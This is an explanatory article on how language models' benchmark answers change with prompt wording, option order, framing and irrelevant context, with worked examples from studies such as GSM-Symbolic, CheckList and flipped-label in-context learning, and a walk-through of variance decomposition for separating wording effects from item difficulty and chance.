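# Measuring How Much AI Models' Answers Depend on Prompt Context as Models Become More Capable

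## What evaluators mean by context and prompt sensitivity

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to other text, its prompt. Developers and outside evaluators compare models by asking each the same questions and counting the correct answers. The count depends partly on how they write the prompt, because a model can answer a question correctly in one version and incorrectly in another that asks for the same thing. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers change when the prompt changes in a way that should not matter.

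Take an easy question about two operations, followed by three altered versions of it.

| Version | Question | Options, in order | Correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One year after surgery, 90% of patients who had operation X are alive, against 85% for operation Y. Which operation has the higher one-year survival rate? | A. Operation Y; B. Operation X; C. Neither; D. Not enough information | B |
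| Reworded | Of the people who undergo operation X, 90% are still living a year later; for operation Y the figure is 85%. After which operation does a larger share of patients survive the first year? | As in the original | B |
| Options reordered | As in the original | A. Not enough information; B. Neither; C. Operation Y; D. Operation X | D |
| Reframed | One year after surgery, 10% of patients who had operation X are dead, against 15% for operation Y. Which operation has the higher one-year survival rate? | As in the original | B |

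The right answer is operation X every time, although its letter changes from B to D when the options are reordered. Suppose a model picks X in the original and Y in the reframed version, where Y has the larger number but the operations are the same. Its score on this question then depends on which version the evaluator used, and it would get full credit on a test containing only the original. One changed answer is weak evidence, since many models generate text partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. The same pattern over several hundred questions would be hard to attribute to chance.

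### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, called items, with an answer key that lists the correct answers. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. GPQA is smaller and harder, with 448 four-option questions that specialists wrote in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field got only 34% of them right, with over half an hour of web access per question on average. Models have since overtaken the specialists. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out in November 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

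Most of this literature uses multiple-choice questions because free-form answers are hard to mark automatically. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can express one idea in many different sentences, and that the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. A fixed list of options avoids this problem. Evaluators who want free-form answers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether the answer is correct.

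Context is everything the model receives besides the bare question, including the instructions, the phrasing, the order of the options, any earlier turns of the conversation, and hints about who is asking. It often includes few-shot examples, which are solved questions placed before the test question. Hendrycks and colleagues began each prompt with a line naming the subject, then added up to five solved questions and the test question, and ended with "Answer:". They took the letter from A to D with the highest probability as the model's answer. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% with the examples and about 37.7% without them (guessing yields 25%). This part of the context therefore added roughly six points to its score. Hardly anyone would call that a defect, since solved examples show what sort of reply the evaluator wants.

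A harness is the software, with its settings, that turns items into prompts, sends them to a model and scores the replies. It supplies much of the context, down to the line breaks. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used harness, cite a comparison in which three implementations of MMLU produced widely different scores and even changed the ranking of the models. They also ran several models on ARC, a set of school science questions, in two common prompt styles. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with the first style and 72.4% with the second, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%. No single correction applied to every model could make two such sets of scores comparable.

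A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. Evaluators first obtained it by adding phrases such as "let's think step by step" to the prompt. On 100 arithmetic word problems from the benchmark GSM8K, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 42% when answering directly and 90% with a chain of thought. When the questions contained typing errors, the score with a chain of thought fell to 70%. A reasoning model is one whose developer has trained it to write a long chain of thought before answering, whether or not the prompt requests one. In some products, reasoning is now a setting. The same paper tests GPT-5.4 with reasoning effort at "none" and at "high", so readers can no longer tell from a model's name alone what an evaluator tested.

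### Wording, ordering and framing

A change of wording keeps the material in the same place but changes the words, or only their layout. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MMLU. The item says the psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed that some motives are "more imperative to survival than others" and asks which approach expresses this. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version replaces "motives" with "motivations", "survival" with "existence", and the correct option with "Ladder of necessities". Across 23 models, such synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points. Rearranging the grammar while keeping the words lowered it by 1.64.

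Part of the larger figure, 7.72 points, may come from information that the synonyms removed. "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, and a psychology student who knew the theory well might hesitate over "a ladder of necessities". *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) defines a change as meaning-preserving when it leaves the expected answer the same and removes nothing that a reader needs to find it. An LLM judge checked samples of the altered questions, and human experts also checked the riskiest alterations, such as merged words and deleted function words. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases.

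Layout can be a surprisingly large part of wording. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, altered nothing except the character that separates one few-shot example from the next, trying 30 of them, among them commas, hash signs and question marks. Between the best and the worst separator, MMLU accuracy differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. (The number before the B in such names gives the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.)

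An ordering change rearranges the answer options, the few-shot examples, or the premises of an argument without changing their wording. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) found that reordering the options had a notable effect on both GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT.

Ordering deserves its own category because models that answer consistently across paraphrases can still change their answers when the order changes. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, applied seven kinds of change to factual and opinion questions, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each question, they measured the share of versions on which a model gave its most frequent answer. The average was 0.913 for paraphrases, 0.808 for format changes and 0.407 for reordered options. Such comparisons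 have to match answers by the option's content, not its letter. Otherwise, a model that correctly chose the same option after it moved from B to D would count as inconsistent.

A change of framing describes the same facts from the opposite side, as the wording about deaths does in the last row of the table above. *CogBias* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed in 1981 that people choose differently when logically equivalent options are described in terms of gains or losses. In their best-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and a programme that will save 200 of them can also be described as one under which 400 will die. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) found the human pattern in models that answer directly, which chose a safe option more often when it was described in terms of lives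 saved rather than lives lost.

Framing also affects advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for high-stakes advice, stating the same probability as a gain in some prompts and as a loss in others. The category of recommendation changed in 32.4% of the groups of matched prompts. Most of those changes were in how uncertain the advice was, and outright reversals were less common. The case for ignoring framing is weaker than the case for ignoring a comma, because a person who chooses to mention deaths rather than survivors may be hinting at something.

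### The studies of 2021 to 2024

The first of the three studies that later work cites most, *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), tested how the order of few-shot examples affects accuracy. GPT-2 and GPT-3 models saw four labelled film-review snippets, in all 24 possible orders, and classified further snippets as positive or negative. Some orders produced accuracy above 85%, close to that of models trained on the full dataset, while others left it near 50%, the level expected from guessing. An order that worked well for one model was of little use for another. For example, the largest GPT-2 model reached 88.7% accuracy with one order, but the next largest reached only 51.6% with the same order.

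Larger models were less sensitive to the prompt on some tasks. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 93.9% accuracy on the film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, compared with 10.8 points for the largest GPT-2. But its accuracy still varied by 7.3 points on a second task, which was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. In 2021, these results could mean either that prompt sensitivity was disappearing as models grew or that it had shifted to harder tasks.

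In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how formatting affects accuracy. They wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent layouts of a prompt, varying details such as the capitalization of "Passage", the punctuation after it, and the numbering style of the options. They defined the spread as the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. People quote the 76-point spread for LLaMA-2-13B on one task, but the median across 53 tasks, 7.5 points, better describes the ordinary case. Even that is a lower bound, since the team sampled only ten formats per task. A spread of 7.5 points is still enough to change which model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, there was about a 14% probability that a different format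 would put the other model ahead by at least two points.

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested how rewording the instructions affects models' performance. The study used about 5,000 checked paraphrases for 39 tasks and ran 20 models, for a total of about 6.5 million question-and-prompt combinations. One model, T0pp, ranked first on a reasoning task under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Replacing the word "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. The study tested each paraphrase on only 100 questions, where a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so the largest differences between paraphrases are probably partly due to chance. The broader result is more reliable, as the choice of paraphrase made a statistically significant difference in 21 of 25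 tasks.

The evidence suggests that having everyone use one best prompt would not solve the problem, because the best prompt depends on the model and the item. Lu and colleagues found that good example orders did not carry over from one model to another, and Sclar and colleagues found that good formats mostly did not either. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found across four models that a phrasing is rarely the best or the worst for every item. The particular pairing of phrasing and item accounted for 54% of the variability on average.

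Many researchers expected prompt sensitivity to disappear in larger models, but the evidence is mixed. The models in the studies described so far were small or early by present standards (the main comparison by Mizrahi and colleagues stopped at 15 billion parameters), and better training might reasonably have been expected to teach a model to ignore a stray colon. Romanou and colleagues describe this assumption as a common response to the findings, but one that has been weakly tested. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of tests of economic decision-making, says that because the models it tests are large, one would expect their prompt sensitivity to be relatively small. Its own check seemed to support this, since swapping 36 personal names in the prompt had no significant effect on the scores, but a change of name is a very mild test. Later results conflict. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity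 of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports less sensitivity in the larger models of a series, while Su and colleagues found Llama-3.1-70B as sensitive to a change of separator as the 8B version.

### Two open questions

When an answer changes with the context, the evaluator has to decide whether the new context justified the change. If the question about the two operations also mentioned that the hospital had lost track of half the patients who had operation X, "Not enough information" could become the better answer, and a model that still chose X would be making a mistake. A model is over-sensitive if it changes its answer without a good reason, and under-sensitive if it keeps its answer despite a good reason to change it. Even when the question is only paraphrased, it can be unclear whether a change is justified. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues that different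 answers to two versions of a question are not evidence of failure if people could legitimately read the versions differently. Evaluators therefore need a way to tell whether reasoning or presentation changed the answer.

The other question is why measuring how much answers depend on the prompt has become harder as models have improved. One would expect it to get easier, because a model that understands a question should answer it the same way however someone words it.

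## Changes that should alter the answer and changes that should not

The flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes between two versions of a prompt. A model that answers "A" to every multiple-choice question has a flip rate of zero, but it is useless. A low flip rate is valuable only if the model does change its answer when the prompt gives it a good reason to. Keeping an answer despite such a reason is called under-sensitivity, and it is easier to overlook than over-sensitivity because a model whose answers stay the same looks reliable.

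Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested a change that should normally reverse a model's answer. They gave 23 models 14 ethical dilemmas and asked separately whether the model agreed that a person should take some action and that the person should not take it. A model that agrees both times has contradicted itself, although its flip rate is zero. The study therefore converted every reply into a verdict for or against the action, so that disagreeing with "should not" counted the same as agreeing with "should". Across these two phrasings and two conditional ones, the rate at which a model endorsed the action differed by an average of 52 percentage points between the most and the least favourable phrasing. Some of that gap may not reflect real inconsistency, because someone who thinks an action is permissible but optional can sensibly disagree with both "should" and "should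 not", and the conversion counts this as inconsistent.

### Invariance tests and directional tests

Software engineers faced a version of this problem before language models existed. Testers normally compare a program's output with the correct output, but often nobody knows the correct output, because the program was written to find it. *Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, proposed making new test cases out of old ones so that testers could check a program without knowing the correct answers. *Metamorphic* here means that one test case is a transformed version of another.

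Suppose the program reports that the shortest driving route from town A to town B is 212 km, on a map where every road runs both ways. The tester may not know whether 212 km is right, but the shortest route from B to A must be the same length, and closing a road can never make the shortest route shorter. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the general procedure. The tester runs the program on the original input, constructs a follow-up input from a known relation, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs satisfy that relation.

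Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the idea to language models in a tool called CheckList, which includes two kinds of paired test. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not change the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a customer's complaint to an airline. A directional test changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction. If the evaluator adds "You are lame." to the complaint, a program that rates how positive a text is should not rate it higher than before.

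When the team changed the place names, which should not affect the rating, the rating changed in 7.6% of cases for BERT and 6.4% for RoBERTa, two research models of the time. When the team added negative phrases, BERT's rating never rose by more than the permitted margin, but RoBERTa's did in 13.2% of cases. RoBERTa would have looked slightly better than BERT if the team had reported only the invariance results.

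A model can also make both kinds of error on the same feature of language, such as the passive voice. Ribeiro and colleagues tested versions of these models trained to decide whether two questions have the same meaning, a task on which both scored about 91% on the standard test. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" mean the same thing, but RoBERTa classified 98.6% of such pairs as different. "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" mean different things, but it classified every such pair as the same.

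Neither kind of paired test requires an answer key. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains that CheckList checks whether a pair of outputs satisfies the expected relation, not whether either output is correct. This makes paired tests easy to produce in large numbers, but a model can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer twice. Evaluators of language models usually work with benchmarks that have answer keys, so they can require the second answer in a directional test to be correct for the altered question, not merely different from the first.

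### Three models and two hundred pairs

Suppose an evaluator tests three models on 100 invariance pairs and 100 directional pairs. In an invariance pair, the second version of a medical question might contain a typo. In a directional pair, it might add that the patient is pregnant, which rules out the drug that was correct before. The first model ignores everything except the bare question. The second treats any change in the prompt as a reason to change its answer. The third mostly distinguishes the changes that matter from those that don't. The figures are invented.

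| | Ignores context | Follows every cue | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance pairs on which the answer changed | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Directional pairs on which it moved to the right new answer | 0 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Over-sensitivity rate | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Under-sensitivity rate | 100% | 5% | 8% |
| Failures over all 200 pairs | 50% | 47.5% | 7% |

Ranking by over-sensitivity rate alone puts the model that ignores context first, and ranking by under-sensitivity rate alone puts the one that follows every cue first. Pooling the failures picks out the third model but makes the other two look nearly identical, even though in a clinic the model that ignores context would recommend the drug to pregnant patients, while the one that follows every cue would change its recommendation because of a typing error.

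The pooled figure also depends on the mix of pairs. With 180 invariance pairs and 20 directional ones, the model that ignores context fails on only 10% of pairs, close to the 6.2% for the model that discriminates, while the cue-follower fails on 81.5%. Many test suites consist mostly of invariance pairs, and Brittlebench, the suite by Romanou and colleagues, contains only changes that are supposed to be harmless. Such studies also report accuracy, which would reveal a model that always answers "A", but a model that answers ordinary questions well and overlooks the pregnancy would still score well on the original questions.

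An evaluator who needs a single number can subtract the share of invariance pairs on which the answer changed from the share of directional pairs on which it changed correctly. This gives 0 for the first model, 0.05 for the second and 0.86 for the third, so both useless models score near zero, as they should. But a model would score 0.5 if it responded to half of the relevant changes and none of the irrelevant ones, or to all of the relevant changes and half of the irrelevant ones. The evaluator therefore still has to report the two rates separately.

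### What counts as the same question

All of this assumes that the evaluator can sort the pairs correctly. Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving for a given task if the expected answer and the information needed to find it stay the same, even if the style or tone changes. A misspelling can therefore preserve meaning even though a model may split the misspelled word into quite different pieces from the original, because a person who makes a typing error still expects the same reply.

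The criterion works well in most of the cases where they applied it, and the few failures their LLM judge found involved small wording changes that affected a question's meaning. Splitting a phrase such as "greater than" can change the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities unclear. The team had already prevented the typing-error routine from changing equations, which suggests that the result depends heavily on someone anticipating where a small change would matter.

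Edits to names are harder to classify. A wrong letter in a fictional shopkeeper's name doesn't affect an arithmetic problem, but a wrong letter or two in a drug name can leave the reader unsure which of two real drugs the writer meant. Hydroxyzine (for itching and anxiety) and hydralazine (for high blood pressure), for example, differ by only a few letters. CheckList shows that the effect of changing a name can also depend on where the change is made. When a model judges whether two questions ask the same thing, replacing a person's name in both questions should not change the verdict, but replacing it in only one of two duplicate questions should. BERT failed 11.8% of the first kind of test and 35.1% of the second. Both kinds replace one name with another, so an evaluator could not separate them using a list of "harmless edits".

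Brittlebench counts adding a persona to the prompt as a meaning-preserving change. This is reasonable for a multiple-choice exam, because the capital of Australia does not depend on who is asking or what role the model plays, but it is much less reasonable for advice. If a patient at home asks what to do about a blood potassium level of 6.8, which is dangerously high, the right answer is to go to an emergency department at once. A doctor on a hospital ward who asks the same question needs to hear about a heart tracing, intravenous calcium, and insulin with glucose. A model that gave both of them the same reply would be under-sensitive, and an evaluator who scored the difference as a flip would be penalising good judgement. If the prompt instead gave the same clinical facts and asked which of four drugs protects the heart, the answer should be the same whether or not it mentioned a doctor.

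So whether a change preserves meaning depends on the question and on what the person wants from the answer, as well as on the edit. The criterion can handle this if someone can say what the expected answer is. But it tests only whether a change *removed* something needed, and a change can also mislead by adding something. A superfluous sentence passes the test if the expected answer stays the same, and the evaluator who wrote the sentence is usually the one who decides that it does.

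### GSM-Symbolic and the clause about small kiwis

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns school arithmetic. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) credits a 2023 study by Shi and colleagues with first showing that one irrelevant sentence lowers models' accuracy on GSM8K problems. People still argue about a 2024 paper, *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple. The team turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways. They gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models, with eight solved examples in each prompt and a request to reason step by step.

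Changing a name is an invariance test, while changing the numbers is a directional one, because the correct total changes with them. The models handled new names better than new numbers. In a further variant, GSM-NoOp, the team added a clause that seems relevant but does not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

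| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an added clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models did no reasoning and instead imitated the steps of solutions in their training data, where nearly every number in a problem has a use. They also tried prompts with eight solved versions of the same problem that left out the extra clause, but this did not bring the scores back up.

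Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, first criticized the statistics in the middle column, pointing out that scores on 100 problems vary by chance. If a model solves each problem with probability 0.8, the standard deviation of its score is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 problems, and its best and worst scores across 50 sets of 100 problems will typically be about 18 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues had called a gap of about 12 points between Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores noteworthy. A standard significance test found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems than on the originals, and one did significantly better.

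The new problems also contained larger numbers. In the one template that the original paper printed in full, the total number of toys ranges from 100 to 500, whereas the source problem has 62. For the model Phi-3.5-mini, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that this change of range alone would lower the chance of getting all three sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%, a fall of 4.5 points, compared with the model's total drop of 5.9 points. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, later confirmed the shift towards larger numbers across the dataset. They reran 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some problems being harder than others, and found a significant change in eight. For five of those eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four alternative prompt formats.

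Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the critics had the wrong picture of understanding, because someone who truly understands a problem should not have an 80% chance of solving it. They argued that if only the names change, a person who solved the original should solve the new version every time, and a person who failed should fail again. Gemma2-9B did not behave like this. This argument is better than the one from average scores because it compares each problem with its own variant, as an invariance test does. But it shows only that certain small models are over-sensitive to names. It does not settle whether a solver who makes occasional slips is "genuinely reasoning", since pupils who understand subtraction also miscopy numbers. The team conceded that the results in the middle column would not be significant under its critics' assumptions.

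None of this affects the last column. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse with the added clauses, and called these results the most interesting in the paper. Długosz and colleagues left the added clauses out of their study. The objection to GSM-NoOp is that the clauses may not have been irrelevant. People usually have a reason for mentioning that five kiwis were small, and the word "but" before the remark encourages the reader to use it.

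*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tested this with GPT-4o and two more recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses, yielding 945 usable problems. Accuracy on these fell by almost as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified the clauses by whether a reasonable solver might act on them, and labeled only 117 truly irrelevant. On those 117, accuracy fell by between zero and two points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

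This is good evidence that much of the apparent failure came from ambiguous problems. One discarded clause, for example, said that three of a basketball player's shots had later been counted as two points rather than three, and a solver would be wrong to ignore it. It is weaker evidence that the newer models can ignore anything irrelevant. A sample of 117 problems could easily miss a fall of three percentage points. A more serious problem is that the auditor that sorted the clauses was itself a language model. If language models share a tendency to use stray numbers, the auditor will tend to label as "ambiguous" the clauses that mislead the models under test, and remove them. It discarded a remark that some goods had cost €12 each last month because both prices might be valid, though most readers would say that last month's price has no bearing on today's bill. When a second model, Claude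 Opus, did the sorting, one auditor kept 12% of the clauses and the other 36%, and their agreement was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With either auditor's selection, however, the newer models' fall was indistinguishable from zero, which counts in their favour.

Some of the original errors are also hard to excuse as charitable readings of the question. In one GSM-NoOp problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the problem asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The reasoning model o1-preview took 10% off. In another, which asked how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins, o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the items that the buyer planned to give away and answered $39 instead of $60. These are clearer cases of over-sensitivity than the kiwi problem. A study that gave people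 the altered problems and recorded how many subtracted the small kiwis would settle more than another audit by a language model.

Ambiguous problems are still worth testing because users write them. In *GSM-Noise*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues built a benchmark around the complex, ill-formed or cluttered inputs that models often receive, and they argue that models typically cannot filter out irrelevant details before they start reasoning. The most helpful reply to the kiwi problem might be "190 kiwis, 5 of them small", but the replication would have marked that reply wrong because, like the original study, it took the last number in each reply as the model's answer.

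### When following the context is the skill

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without further training. Given a few film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", a model can label a new one in two ways. It can rely on what it learned in training about those words, or it can infer from the examples which kind of text goes with which label. On ordinary examples both methods give the same answer, so accuracy does not show which one the model used.

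*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed the labels on the examples in a prompt to test whether models would learn from them. In the extreme condition, every favourable review in the prompt was labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive", with 16 examples of each label. The answer key for the test reviews did not change. A model that ignored the examples would therefore keep its usual accuracy, while a model that learned the reversed rule would score well below the 50% expected from guessing. The paper applied this test to six two-label tasks, using models from the GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex and PaLM families, all now several generations old.

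Small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat as the share of reversed labels rose, and often did not fall below guessing even when every label was reversed. The largest models followed the examples, even against the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative". The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it had reversed all its usual answers, it would have scored 100 − 90.3 = 9.7%. If we assume, as a simplification, that it reversed its usual answer on a share *f* of the items and kept it on the rest, then 9.7*f* + 90.3(1 − *f*) = 22.5, so *f* is about 0.84, or roughly five items in six.

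In a second experiment, the team replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which carry no hint of the task, so the models could learn what to do only from the examples. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while the one with 540 billion did well. In these experiments, the more capable models depended more on context.

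Training mattered as well as size. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made the PaLM models better at learning from "foo" and "bar" but worse at following reversed labels. With every label reversed, the untuned models' accuracy fell as low as 31%, while the tuned models' accuracy never fell below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) showed that training a model on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels largely restored its ability to follow reversed labels, although the training included none. How far the prompt overrides what a model already knows therefore depends partly on its developer's choices, whether or not the developer intended that effect, and cannot be inferred from the model's size alone.

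Whether the model should follow reversed labels depends on how many are reversed. If all 32 examples are reversed, the most likely explanation is that whoever wrote the prompt is using the words in an unusual way and wants the model to do the same. If only three are reversed, they are probably mistakes, and the model should ignore them. Somewhere in between, sensible people would disagree. A model that distinguishes these cases well would therefore ignore reversed labels when there are few and follow them once there are enough, and neither behavior would be a fault.

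Wei and colleagues treat the fall from 90.3% to 22.5% as evidence of an ability, though it is larger than any in the GSM-NoOp table above, because they consider the labels in the prompt to be instructions. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat a similar fall as a failure because they consider the remark about small kiwis irrelevant. We cannot tell from the scores whether either judgment is correct. An evaluator needs some standard of what was relevant to score a capable model's dependence on context as an error.

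For exam questions, the answer key mostly settles whether a change to the prompt should change the answer. For advice, or for word problems with stray remarks in them, the evaluator needs several people to judge each pair of prompts before any model is tested on it. They should say whether the answer should stay the same, change, or could reasonably do either. Pairs where either is reasonable should not count toward an error rate. The evaluator can also state in the prompt how to treat stray remarks. Ivanova and colleagues suggest telling the model that some of the information may be irrelevant and rerunning the test. If the model then stops subtracting the small kiwis, it had probably misjudged what the questioner wanted. If it still subtracts them, that explanation is much weaker.

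## Separating the effect of wording from item difficulty and chance

A model's answers may change even when an evaluator changes the prompts only in ways that shouldn't affect them. Wording is one possible cause, but results also vary because some items are harder than others however they are phrased, and because a model that generates text partly at random can get an item right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Statisticians separate these causes by splitting the variance, which measures how much results vary, into a part for each.

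### Splitting the variance

Let Y be 1 when an answer is correct and 0 when it is not. If a share *p* of all answers is correct, the variance of Y is *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero when every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and it peaks at 0.25 when half are right. Romanou and colleagues divide it into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between items + average variance within items

To get the between-item variance, the evaluator calculates the share of prompt versions on which the model got each item right, then takes the variance of those shares. The within-item variance is the variance across the versions of each item, averaged over the items. The brittleness score is the within-item variance divided by the total variance.

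The table below gives invented results for four items, each in four versions.

| Item | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Share correct | Variance within the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The model got 9 of the 16 answers right, a share of 0.5625, so the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246. The four items' shares differ from 0.5625 by 0.4375, 0.1875, −0.0625 and −0.5625. The squares of these differences average 0.137, which is the variance between items. The last column averages 0.109, which is the variance within items. The two parts add up to the total, and the brittleness score is 0.109 / 0.246 = 0.44.

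A score of 0 means the model's success on an item never depended on the version, and a score of 1 means every item had the same share of correct answers, so all the variation came from the versions. The score also depends on which items are in the test. Removing item 4, which the model fails in every version, lowers the total variance to 0.188, raises the within-item part to 0.146, and raises the score from 0.44 to 0.78, although the model has not changed. Brittleness scores are therefore best for comparing models on the same items.

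The within-item part also mixes two effects. Version 4 is worse than version 1 overall, with the model getting 25% of the items right on version 4 and 75% on version 1. The variance of the four versions' scores is 0.043, about two-fifths of the within-item total of 0.109. The remaining 0.066 comes from particular pairings of version and item. Unlike the overall differences between versions, these pairing effects largely cancel out when an evaluator averages over many items.

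Two tasks can have the same average accuracy but differ in how much results vary on the same question and how much they vary between questions. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement by the US standards agency, gives an example in which a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. One task asks questions about small tables of data, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more between table questions than between logic questions.

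### What chance adds

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. With any higher setting, the variance has a third part:

Var(Y) = variance between items + variance between versions of an item + variance between runs of the same version

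The evaluator now has to average over repeated runs before calculating the first two parts. Suppose a model gets an item right in 90% of runs with version A and in 50% with version B. The average is 70%, so the variance for this item is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each version's success rate is 0.2 from the average, so wording contributes 0.2² = 0.04. Chance contributes the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. Chance therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the variance, even though the two wordings' success rates differ by 40 percentage points.

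In the same example, if the evaluator runs each version once, one answer will be right and the other wrong 50% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5). But part of this flip rate is chance, because two runs of version A differ in this way 18% of the time and two runs of version B 50% of the time, an average of 34%. Only the excess of 16 points is due to wording. In general, if the success rates are *p* and *q*, the excess is exactly (*p* − *q*)².

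An evaluator who runs each version of an item only once cannot separate the effect of wording from chance. For example, a model might ignore wording and have a 0.9 probability of getting each item right. Single runs of many versions would then produce scattered errors within every item and almost no difference between items, giving a brittleness score close to 1 even though wording has no effect. Because the variance between runs cannot be negative, the within-item variance from single runs is an upper bound on the variance due to wording, apart from sampling error. Romanou and colleagues, who ran each version once, describe their figures as upper bounds. The bound applies only to the kinds of change they tested, and harsher changes could produce a higher score.

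Setting the temperature to zero reduces random variation in a model's answers but doesn't eliminate it. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hardware runs many calculations in parallel and groups requests into batches, which slightly changes how numbers are rounded. If one token changes early in a long reply, much of what follows can change too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites earlier work in which these effects gave accuracy at temperature zero a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

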